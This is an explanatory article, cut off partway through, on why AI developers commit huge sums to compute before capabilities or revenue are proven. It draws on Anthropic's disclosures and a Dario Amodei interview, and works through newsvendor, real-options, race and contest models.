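# Why AI developers buy computing power before capabilities are proven: the race to be first and its risks for safety

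## What does it mean to buy compute before a capability is proven?

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer, meaning a company whose models are among the most capable of the day, has to order compute a year or two before it comes online. When it orders, it does not know what its next models will be able to do or how much customers will pay for them. Developers still place very large orders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in November 2026 that it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue over the first nine months of that year was $33.2 billion.

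One explanation for buying on this scale is that developers are racing to be first. A developer may expect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, to arrive soon, and may expect the first company to build it to take most of the gains. A developer that believes both could rationally spend early, even at some risk of ruin. To judge whether this reasoning is sound and whether it motivates the companies, readers need some background on what the money buys.

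### What compute is for

The building accounts for about a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the computing equipment for the rest, according to a rule of thumb in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements. The industry measures the size of a centre by the power it draws. One gigawatt, the usual unit for the largest sites, is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

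Developers use compute for training, other research and serving. Training produces a new model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well and then does well at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Other research covers experiments with new methods, trial runs and the developer's own use of its models. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for users, and is the only use that brings in money directly.

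Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it decides how much goes to customers and how much to research, but its filing for a stock market listing gives enough information to estimate the shares. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Most of the compute Anthropic buys therefore earns nothing until a later model sells. A year earlier, the share for serving customers was as high as 44%.

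Developers put so much into training because more compute has tended to produce better models. In an interview from early 2026, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that progress depends on a few inputs, chiefly raw compute, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. He thinks clever techniques matter much less.

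The returns diminish, though. Amodei describes them as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to a model's score. A developer that raises its yearly training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4. Because log₁₀ 1.4 is about 0.15, the extra $20 billion buys about 15% of the gain that a tenfold increase would bring. To improve steadily through compute alone, a developer must therefore keep multiplying its budget.

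Amodei runs a company that is raising money based on this pattern. He says that other developers have published log-linear results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic finds the same across a wide range of tasks. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objects that the well-known public curves cover the stage in which models learn to predict text, and that nobody has published an equivalent law for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Even if a developer could forecast its next model's score accurately, it might not know at what score a model becomes able to do a skilled scientist's job.

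### From forecast to bill

Suppose a developer decides in mid-2026 that it will want another gigawatt of computing capacity. It forecasts how much training its researchers will want to do in 2028 and how much customers will want to buy, then signs a contract with a supplier or starts building. Amodei puts the wait that follows at a year or two, and Anthropic's filing describes capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

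The gigawatt comes online at the start of 2028, and the payments begin. Amodei puts the cost at roughly $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, but he was doing the sums in his head, so the figure is reliable only to about an order of magnitude. His examples assume that a buyer pays for five years, so our developer would owe $50–75 billion in total, with the last payment due in 2032. A forecast made in 2026 therefore has to stay roughly right for six years.

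A compute commitment is a contract or construction decision that obliges a developer to pay for future compute, even if the developer doesn't use it. For example, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and to pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Only a material breach by Amazon would release Anthropic from this obligation.

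Other contracts are less binding. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, could run to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Nscale, a smaller data-centre company, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters saw an earlier draft of the filing with a total of at least $518 billion, and reported that about 80% of that spending either could not be cancelled or would be owed regardless of use. So the large totals in the press include some money that Anthropic could still decide not to spend.

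Ordering too little compute can also be expensive, because a developer that runs short must turn customers away or rent capacity at short notice, which typically costs more per unit. Anthropic rented short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) says these purchases took the company from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

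### Owning, renting and the size of the sums

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta build their own data centres. Their spending on buildings and chips is capital expenditure, the accounting term for spending on long-lived assets. Anthropic mostly rents. Its rent is a running cost, its promise to keep paying is a compute commitment, and the capital expenditure is the builder's. Amazon, for instance, has built a campus called Rainier for training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon's construction spending and Anthropic's payments to Amazon cover some of the same machines, so adding the two totals counts those machines twice.

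Some companies are not purely owners or renters. Microsoft both owns and rents, and as of March 2026 it had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than twice the figure nine months earlier, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Anthropic has started on an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, which falls between renting cloud services and owning data centres. Partners supply the site, the power and the day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune.

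The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the forecast for 2026 at $755 billion, nearly five times the 2022 figure. Some of this money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, so the totals overstate spending on AI, particularly in the early years.

More recent guidance points to about the same level. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' statements at the end of October 2026 and gets $720–740 billion, excluding Oracle. That total includes $170 billion for Microsoft, which the Taiwanese news site udn assigns to the financial year ending in June 2027 (*微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*).

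These companies used to pay for property and equipment out of their profits. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, the five spent $230.4 billion on it in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others drew on reserves or raised money. Aldasoro and colleagues had already seen AI firms turning to debt by January, and warned that it could amplify the damage if the expected returns fail to appear.

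Commitments cover much longer periods than a year's capital expenditure, so any comparison of the two should include the dates. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is payable through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and much of the rest runs as far as 2045.

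### Two things that may be unproven

When a developer signs a contract for 2028 computing power, it may be wrong about capability, because the models may not be able to do the work by then. It may also be wrong about revenue, because models that can do the work may take years to find enough paying customers. People often use "unproven" to cover both risks, but much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

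Amodei distinguishes between how fast models improve and how fast they spread through the economy, and he expects both to be fast, with the spread lagging behind. He gives a 90% chance that transformative AI, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", will arrive within ten years, though he expects it much sooner. In the slowest case he finds plausible, it arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue doesn't reach the trillions until 2030. Most technologies have a longer lag, but two years is still a long time for developers to carry bills of this size.

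The lag has mundane causes. An individual programmer can start using a coding tool at once, but a large company has to complete legal review and security checks and roll the tool out to its staff, so it ends up many months behind.

Patel doubts this explanation. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and its copies can share knowledge, so a truly capable one ought to be easier to take on than a new employee. If firms are slow to adopt it, perhaps it is not that capable. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, since weak sales could result from either slow adoption or limited capability. Amodei replies that even Claude Code, a programming tool that is very easy to set up, has spread faster among small firms than among large ones. This shows that some lag exists for a product that works, but not that lag accounts for all the missing revenue.

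If the capability arrives late, the developer can use the capacity that customers do not want for research, which might bring the capability closer, provided that sales of existing models or new investment can cover the payments. But if the revenue arrives late, the developer may run out of money even if it has already built the system it was racing to build.

Anthropic's sales would have to keep growing just to cover its upcoming commitments and pay its staff. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, scaled up to a full year, is $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027. Most of the large supply contracts bind Anthropic for years, but its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) puts this mismatch in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

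### The argument for spending first

With these terms in place, the argument from the race has four premises:

1. **Transformative AI is near.** It will arrive within the life of the contracts that developers are signing now. *When should a confident developer buy early if it has no rivals?* tests how sure of the date a developer has to be.
2. **Compute decides who reaches it.** A developer with much less compute than its rivals will not get there first. *How does a rival's spending change the choice?* tests this one.
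3. **The first to arrive keeps a lasting gain.** Later arrivals cannot fully recover what they lost by being late. The test comes in *What would the first developer win, and would it last?*
4. **Compute must be ordered in advance.** A developer that waits for proof will not have the capacity when it needs it. This belongs with the first premise, under *When should a confident developer buy early if it has no rivals?*

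The conclusion is that a developer should order compute before the capability is proven, and should accept some risk of ruin in doing so.

The case for buying early depends on all four premises. If transformative AI is twenty years away, chips ordered today will be obsolete before it arrives. If better researchers or better methods can make up for fewer chips, a company can delay the spending. A company that could cheaply copy the leader a few months later would have little reason to risk bankruptcy to be first, and one that could buy a gigawatt of computing capacity on the day it needed it would wait until the capability was proven.

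The fourth premise starts with the strongest support because the long waits are documented, although Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term purchases show that a late buyer can get some compute if it pays enough. The second premise already looks weaker than it sounds because, on a log-linear curve, outspending a rival by 40% produces a slightly better model, which may not be a decisive advantage.

The argument can also be used either to justify early spending or to explain it. It justifies early spending only if its premises are true, but it can explain what companies do even if the premises are false, as long as the people running them believe the premises and act on them. *Is the race the reason developers spend early?* compares that explanation with more ordinary ones, such as customers already waiting for capacity.

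## When should a confident developer buy early if it has no rivals?

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic doesn't buy far more compute if transformative AI is only a year or two away. Amodei had just described a 50/50 hunch that his "country of geniuses" would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps three. Yet two months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), he had suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI. Patel found these views hard to reconcile, because a system that can do everything a Nobel laureate can do would have a market worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expects one soon should want the biggest data centre they can get.

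Rivals complicate the answer, so suppose for now that the developer has none and only has to work out what is best for itself.

### The trillion-dollar order

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, a developer that expected this growth would have to order the compute for $1 trillion in annual revenue almost immediately. Amodei imagines that compute costing $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

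He won't place that order because, he says, no hedge (a side bet that pays out when the main bet fails) could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue reached only $800 billion. He expects the same result if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

In the $800 billion case, the developer has promised all its forecast revenue to suppliers, so any shortfall causes a loss. Later in the interview, Amodei gives a less risky example, which he stresses is only a toy model. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion. At that ratio of revenue to compute spending, a developer expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute a year. The table shows how much each order would leave the developer, in billions of dollars a year, before staff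 and other costs.

| Revenue at the end of 2027 | After a $1,000 billion bill | After a $667 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (as forecast) | 0 | +333 |
| 800 | −200 | +133 |
| 250 (fivefold growth) | −750 | −417 |
| 100 (a year late) | −900 | −567 |

With the smaller order, the developer survives a shortfall of a fifth, but a year's delay leaves a gap of more than half a trillion dollars, which someone must cover for it to survive. With the larger order, a year's delay leaves a gap of $900 billion, more than the $755 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together are forecast to spend on capital expenditure in 2026. Amodei's argument is therefore much stronger about a delay than about a shortfall to $800 billion.

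Forecasting errors this large are easy to make. A company that grows about 21% a month grows tenfold in a year, and one that grows about 14% a month grows fivefold. Starting from the same size, the first is four times as large as the second after two years. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into a very wide range of outcomes one to two years out.

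Amodei says Anthropic bought enough compute to keep up with demand if growth was strong, but not if it continued at the full tenfold rate. He also says things would have to go pretty badly before the company got into financial trouble. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American AI infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. Anthropic may still have been taking a bigger risk for its size, because $50 billion was about five times its yearly revenue at the time and Amazon has other businesses to fall back on.

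### Could the systems pay for themselves?

Amodei predicts AI that amounts to a country of geniuses, and Patel thinks the worry about slow customers doesn't fit that prediction. He argues that if JPMorgan or Moderna doesn't want to use the geniuses, they can start their own company. If their new drug has to spend a year in clinical trials, the developer can still put them to work on AI research. Patel says he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute for actual geniuses.

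Buying early only works if the developer has the money when the bills come due. AI research brings in no money until it produces something customers will buy, and even a company run by geniuses would need customers, licences and trials. Patel allows a year for trials, during which compute would cost $1 trillion. A developer that could show investors a working country of geniuses might be able to borrow enough to get through that year, so Patel's case depends heavily on whether lenders would provide the money.

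Amodei replies by asking how much more a developer would gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. On the log-linear curve the answer is not much. Since log₁₀(1,000/300) is about 0.52, the extra $700 billion a year buys only about half the gain of a tenfold increase. Patel answers that the difference matters if a competitor is spending a trillion, which is the subject of *How does a rival's spending change the choice?*

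A developer might have reason to buy early even without a competitor. The log-linear pattern describes how a model improves with more training, but a developer that already had a country of geniuses could spend the extra compute on running more of them, and twice as many workers might do nearly twice as much work. Patel hints at this when he says that even diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high, and when he points out that human wages total about $50 trillion a year. Neither man could offer evidence, because nobody had such a system to measure.

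Patel thinks the geniuses are a long way off, so he considers Anthropic's caution sensible and isn't recommending the $5 trillion order. He objects that Amodei is spending like someone who expects trillions of dollars of revenue in ten years, while saying it will come much sooner.

Amodei rejects this and says he finds it hard to see a world without trillions in revenue before 2030. He adds that the industry as a whole is already building on the scale Patel has in mind. By his rough estimate, it is adding 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that each year, which gives about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. No single company could get that much in 2027 at any price, since the world can't produce it. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that supply was already tight in the spring of 2026, when the head of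 a cloud company said all the power available through the end of the year was reserved.

### A rule for ordering in advance

Economists have a standard rule for problems like deciding how much computing power a developer should order. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day. *The Newsvendor Problem*, an online guide, traces it to work by Francis Edgeworth in 1888 and by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak in 1951.

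Suppose the developer has already ordered some quantity Q and is considering one more unit. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. If demand is higher than Q, the extra unit earns a profit, c_u, that the developer would otherwise have missed. If demand is Q or less, the unit sits idle and costs c_o. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

(1 − F(Q)) × c_u > F(Q) × c_o

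The developer should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

F(Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The developer should buy enough computing power that the probability of meeting all demand equals the profit lost on each unit it is short, divided by the sum of that profit and the cost of each unit left unused.

In Amodei's toy model, $50 billion of serving compute brings in $150 billion, or $3 per dollar of compute. A developer that buys a dollar too little therefore loses $2 of profit, and one that buys a dollar too much loses $1 if it can't resell the compute. The developer should order enough to have a 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, chance of meeting all the demand.

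In an invented example, a developer that believes in tenfold growth has a revenue forecast for the end of 2027 with a 30% chance of $100 billion, a 40% chance of $250 billion and a 30% chance of $1 trillion. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* explains that when demand comes in steps like this, the buyer picks the smallest order whose probability of covering demand reaches the fraction, here two-thirds. Revenue has a 70% chance of being $250 billion or less, so the developer should buy enough compute to serve $250 billion, even though it considers $1 trillion a real possibility. But if the chance of $1 trillion rises to 35% and the chance of $100 billion falls to 25%, the developer should buy enough for the full trillion. It should buy for tenfold growth if it thinks the chance is better than one in three, even if it thinks that growth is unlikely.

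That threshold depends on which costs are counted. Customers who meet a shortage may leave for good. *Shortage Penalty*, a worked exercise with the same price and cost as Amodei's example, adds a $1 penalty for each missed sale, which raises the threshold from 67% to 75%. Anthropic faced something like this penalty by April 2026, when its customers were hitting usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Without the penalty, the threshold would be 80% if the developer could resell unused compute for half of what it paid. Amodei also points out that spare serving capacity can go to research, so it isn't entirely wasted.

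Spending on training, by contrast, makes early buying harder to justify. If the developer insists on matching every dollar of serving compute with a dollar of training compute, it has to spend $2 to earn $3. The profit per dollar of compute drops to 50 cents, and the fraction falls to one-third. The developer would then need more than a two-in-three chance of tenfold growth before buying for it.

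A developer that follows the two-thirds rule perfectly will still run short a third of the time, so a shortage doesn't show that its original order was a mistake. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster, also named Patel, that Amodei's caution had left Anthropic badly placed compared with OpenAI, which had signed enormous deals. He may have been right about the result, since Anthropic's sales did outgrow its capacity, as *Is the race the reason developers spend early?* describes, but Anthropic's order could still have been sensible when it was made.

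### Adding ruin

The rule maximizes average profit, and it counts a loss that closes the company like any other loss. In the version of the forecast with a 35% chance of a trillion dollars, the recommended order costs about $333 billion a year. The developer has a 65% chance of losing money on it, either $83 billion or $233 billion a year. A developer that could make this bet a hundred times should probably take it, but one that goes bankrupt the first time can't try again.

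Rao describes the choice roughly this way in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a podcast transcript. A developer that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier, but may survive to buy more next year.

An invented example shows how this changes the decision. The developer chooses between a large purchase and a small one, and its revenue arrives either on time or late. The numbers are what the company is worth afterwards, in arbitrary units, with zero meaning bankruptcy.

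| | Revenue on time | Revenue late |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchase | 300 | 0 |
| Small purchase | 200 | 100 |

Let p be the probability that revenue is on time. The large purchase is worth 300p on average, and the small one is worth 200p + 100(1 − p), or 100 + 100p. The large purchase is better when

300p > 100 + 100p

which means p > 0.5. The developer should make the large purchase only if it thinks revenue is more likely than not to be on time.

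The 50% threshold comes from the numbers in the table. The large purchase earns 100 more than the careful one if revenue is on time and 100 less if it is late, so the developer needs better than even odds that revenue will be on time. If the large purchase paid 500 when revenue was on time, a 25% chance would be enough. If a careful company were worth 150 after a delay, because it was still in business when the customers came, the developer would need a 60% chance. The threshold depends on how the extra prize from the large purchase compares with the value of surviving a delay.

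Counting failure as zero also leaves out the losses of suppliers and lenders. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so when a developer fails while owing hundreds of billions of dollars, its suppliers and lenders bear the rest. An order can therefore be a good bet for the developer's owners even when it is a bad one for everyone involved taken together.

### Why confidence in the capability is not enough

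In the example, p is the chance that the revenue arrives on time. The models have to be good enough by the date the developer planned for, and customers have to start paying soon enough afterwards, so p is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its models will be able to do the work by 2028, but sees only a 50% chance that enough customers will pay for it by then. The chance that revenue arrives on time is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, so the small purchase is better. Even if the developer were certain of the capability, the chance would rise only to 50%, which would make the two purchases equally good. At 90% confidence in the capability, it would need to be at least 56% confident that enough customers would pay before the large purchase made sense.

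Amodei is in roughly this position. He is very confident that the technology won't be late by much, but he suggests that the trillions in revenue could take one or two years to follow, and says he could stretch that to five. Because the timing of revenue is so uncertain, a developer can be as optimistic about AI as he is and still be right to turn down the trillion-dollar order.

This also clarifies where he and Patel disagree. Patel in effect says that once the capability exists, the second probability is close to 100%, because real geniuses would find a way to make money. If Patel is right, being sure of the capability is nearly enough to justify buying early. But his claim is about how quickly companies, regulators and patients respond to a new kind of worker, which better forecasts of AI progress can't settle.

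A developer that spends first needs the money from transformative AI to arrive before it runs out of ways to pay its bills, which could happen years before a five-year contract ends. The argument for spending first therefore needs a stronger premise than the one it began with, that transformative AI will arrive within the life of the contracts developers are signing now.

### The value of waiting

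So far the developer has had to choose its order once, with no chance to change it later. In practice it could buy a little now, watch its revenue for a year, and then decide whether to buy more. The benefit of delaying a purchase it can't undo is called the option value of waiting, and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the standard book on the subject.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

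If the firm spends $800 on a factory now, the factory's widgets are worth $1,100 in today's money, so the firm makes $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price goes up. There is a 50% chance that it spends $800 next year on a factory that is then worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. Half of $850 is $425, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86 because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that it would regret.

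Because the firm can wait, it should build now only if the chance of the higher price is at least 88%. If it had to choose between building now and never building, a 20% chance would be enough for it to break even.

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) modeled a project whose value keeps changing and found that, with reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The developer in Amodei's toy example, with $150 billion of revenue from $100 billion of compute, would not meet that threshold. Pindyck separately studied how much capacity a firm should build, and found that even moderate uncertainty makes the best amount much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its investment.

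Amodei complained that no hedge could save him, but even a perfect hedge might not justify buying early. In Pindyck's example, the firm can hedge by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price. This doesn't make building now more attractive, because the firm's investors can already spread the risk. A hedge would be more useful to a developer that might go bankrupt, but that developer might still do better to wait, because a hedge wouldn't restore the option of not buying.

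### What makes waiting less valuable

Long delivery times give a developer a reason to buy early. The widget factory is available as soon as the firm orders it, whereas a data centre takes a year or two. If compute were available instantly, a developer could wait for demand to appear and then buy exactly what it needed. With a two-year delivery time, a developer that waited for demand before ordering would miss two years of sales.

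Suppose customers are certain to come, but nobody knows when. The developer can order Amodei's $50 billion a year of serving compute now, on a five-year contract, or order it when customers appear and wait two years for delivery. The capacity earns $100 billion a year in profit when full and loses $50 billion a year when empty. If customers are there on the first day, ordering early leaves the developer $200 billion better off, because it gains two years of sales it would otherwise have missed. If they come a year late, the developer pays for an empty year and is still $150 billion ahead. It is $50 billion ahead even after a three-year delay, and falls behind only when the delay reaches four years. These figures leave out interest and the chance to buy better chips later, but they suggest that a developer that can afford the empty years should be willing to order well before it has proof.

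Uncertainty usually makes firms invest less, but *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that a long wait for delivery can reverse this effect. In its reworked version of a model by Bar-Ilan and Strange, more uncertainty reduces investment when delivery is quick. When delivery is slow enough, some additional uncertainty increases investment, though too much still discourages it.

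If compute must be ordered in advance, a developer has reason to buy early, provided that demand eventually comes. If demand never comes, the long contract commits the developer to paying $250 billion for compute it doesn't need.

**Resale.** McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would be worthless if a firm could always recover its investment. Compute may hold its value. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) summarises an interview in which Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia's H100 chips are worth more than they were three years earlier, because better models get more valuable work out of each chip. A buyer can also arrange a resale in advance. According to The Information, Meta has agreed to buy any chip capacity that the data-centre company Nebius doesn't sell.

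A developer may have to sell its compute when few others want it. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which is only useful for making steel. When demand for steel falls, the plant loses value, and other steel companies don't want it either. Similarly, if AI revenue is late everywhere, every developer will have compute to spare and few will want to buy more. Compute should be easy to sell if a developer has only lost its customers to somebody else. But selling can be slow even in good times, since compute still lacks a liquid, transparent market, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*.

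A developer that can cancel its contract can reserve compute now and decide later whether to keep it. This gives it most of the benefit of waiting without losing its place in the queue. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models a similar case, in which a project earns nothing until it is finished but its owner can change the pace of spending as news comes in. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI has this flexibility, but most of Anthropic's commitments don't, so it can't rely on cancelling if there is a long delay.

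A delay ruins a developer only if it can't raise new capital to keep going. In the two-outcome example, if investors would always cover the shortfall, the large purchase would no longer pay zero when revenue was late. The developer could then justify the purchase even if it were much less confident that revenue would arrive on time.

Lenders have been willing to take on some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic to use. The chip company Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion of loans is paying for data centres that Anthropic leases through Fluidstack, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of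 frontier compute.

But these loans get data centres built, and Anthropic still has to make the payments. If revenue arrives a year late, Anthropic will have to ask investors for more money just as they see that the forecasts were wrong. They might decide that the geniuses are worth waiting another year for, as Patel probably would. A developer that places the trillion-dollar order is betting that its investors will choose to wait.

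## How does a rival's spending change the choice?

Patel replied to Amodei that spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion matters if a competitor is spending the trillion. A rival's spending can turn a bad purchase into a good one, but only if coming second is much worse than tying.

### When a rival has already bought

In the two-outcome example, the developer had no rival and needed a better than 50% chance that revenue would arrive on time to justify the large purchase. If a rival has already made that purchase, the payoffs change only if revenue arrives on time. In that case, a developer that matches the rival has to share the market and ends up with 250 instead of 300. A developer that makes the small purchase ends up with nothing, because all customers prefer the rival's better model.

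| | Revenue on time | Revenue late |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 250 | 0 |
| Small purchase | 0 | 100 |

With p again standing for the chance that revenue is on time, matching is worth 250p on average and the small purchase is worth 100(1 − p). Matching is better when

250p > 100(1 − p)

which means p > 100/350, or about 29%.

The rival's spending makes both choices worse, but it hurts the small purchase far more. The developer that saw a 45% chance of revenue on time was right to buy small when it was alone, but it is now right to match the rival's purchase, even though its forecast has not changed.

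The same calculation works for any payoffs. Let G be what the large purchase adds if revenue is on time, and S what the small purchase saves if revenue is late. The developer should buy large when

p > S / (G + S)

| Situation | Large purchase, on time | Small purchase, on time | Small purchase, late | Chance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 300 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Rival has bought large | 250 | 0 | 100 | 29% |
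| Rival's bankruptcy helps the survivor | 250 | 0 | 200 | 44% |
| Equal rivals compete profits away | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone does well | 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 67% |

If a rival goes bankrupt in a bust, a cautious developer might pick up customers, staff and cheap chips. If that makes the cautious developer worth 200, the chance of success needed to justify matching the rival's spending rises to 44%. Two developers that match each other might also fight a price war. If that cuts the payoff from matching to 100, the required chance returns to 50%.

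The last row has by far the largest prize and the weakest case for matching. A developer that would make 950 by trailing has little reason to risk everything for another 50. Trillions of dollars in AI revenue therefore don't justify a race unless a developer that comes second misses most of them, which is the subject of *What would the first developer win, and would it last?*

### When the rival is deciding too

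The rival faces the same choice. Suppose neither developer has bought yet, and that a developer with a cautious rival does as well as one with no rival. Each developer's best choice then depends on the chance that revenue arrives on time.

| Chance of revenue on time | Best choice for each developer | Better outcome for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | Buy small, whatever the rival does | Both buy small |
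| 29–50% | Do whatever the rival does | Both buy small |
| 50–67% | Buy large, whatever the rival does | Both buy small |
| Above 67% | Buy large, whatever the rival does | Both buy large |

At 40%, each developer averages 140 if both buy small and 100 if both buy large. Neither wants to be the only one to buy large, because it would then average 120 instead of 140. But a developer that expects its rival to buy large should do the same, because it would average only 60 by staying small. Two developers could end up in an expensive race only because each expected the other to buy large.

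At 60%, a developer would gain by buying large even if it trusted its rival to stay small. Each would average 160 if both stayed small and 150 if both bought large, but either could get 180 by being the only one to buy large. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by buying large, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had stayed small.

These ranges assume that a developer gains nothing extra by outspending a cautious rival. If it also took some of the rival's customers, and so made 350 instead of 300, buying large would be the best choice at 40% or above.

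Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. He scores investing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual investment at 2 and being left behind at 1, so a company should invest whatever its rivals do. This would explain why executives can say that spending looks overheated and still increase it.

The scores rest on the assumption that falling behind threatens a company's existence while overinvesting only costs it money. That is plausible for Alphabet or Microsoft, which have other profitable businesses. For a developer that could go bankrupt, mutual investment might be worse than being left behind. If those two scores swap places, the dilemma becomes the game of chicken, in which a developer should hold back if it is sure that its rival will invest.

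Goswami calls his table an approximation. He points out that a rival's spending also makes catching up harder by using up scarce talent and supplies, and that diminishing returns to compute would weaken the case for investing. A table with only two choices also doesn't show how much a developer should spend.

### How much should each developer spend?

Economists study this question with models of contests, in which every entrant pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize. The simplest kind works like a raffle, where a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends a third of the total has a one-in-three chance.

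Suppose the prize is worth V, the developer spends x, and its rivals together spend Y. Its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The developer should keep spending until that dollar brings in exactly a dollar, which happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

If there are n identical developers, Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

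x = V(n − 1)/n²

When three developers compete for a $900 billion prize, each spends $200 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $300 billion on average, so its expected profit is $100 billion. The winner makes $700 billion, and the other two each lose $200 billion, which may ruin them even though the bet was sensible when they made it.

| Developers | Each spends ($bn) | Total spending ($bn) | Each expects to make ($bn) |
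|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 225 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 100 |
| 5 | 144 | 720 | 36 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | 9 |

As more developers join, each spends less, but together they use up more of the prize.

Most of this spending changes nobody's chances. If the three developers agreed to spend $20 billion each, they would still have equal odds, and each would expect to make $280 billion. But one of them could break the agreement, spend $150 billion, and raise its chance of winning to 79%. It would then expect to make about $560 billion, so the agreement would need enforcement.

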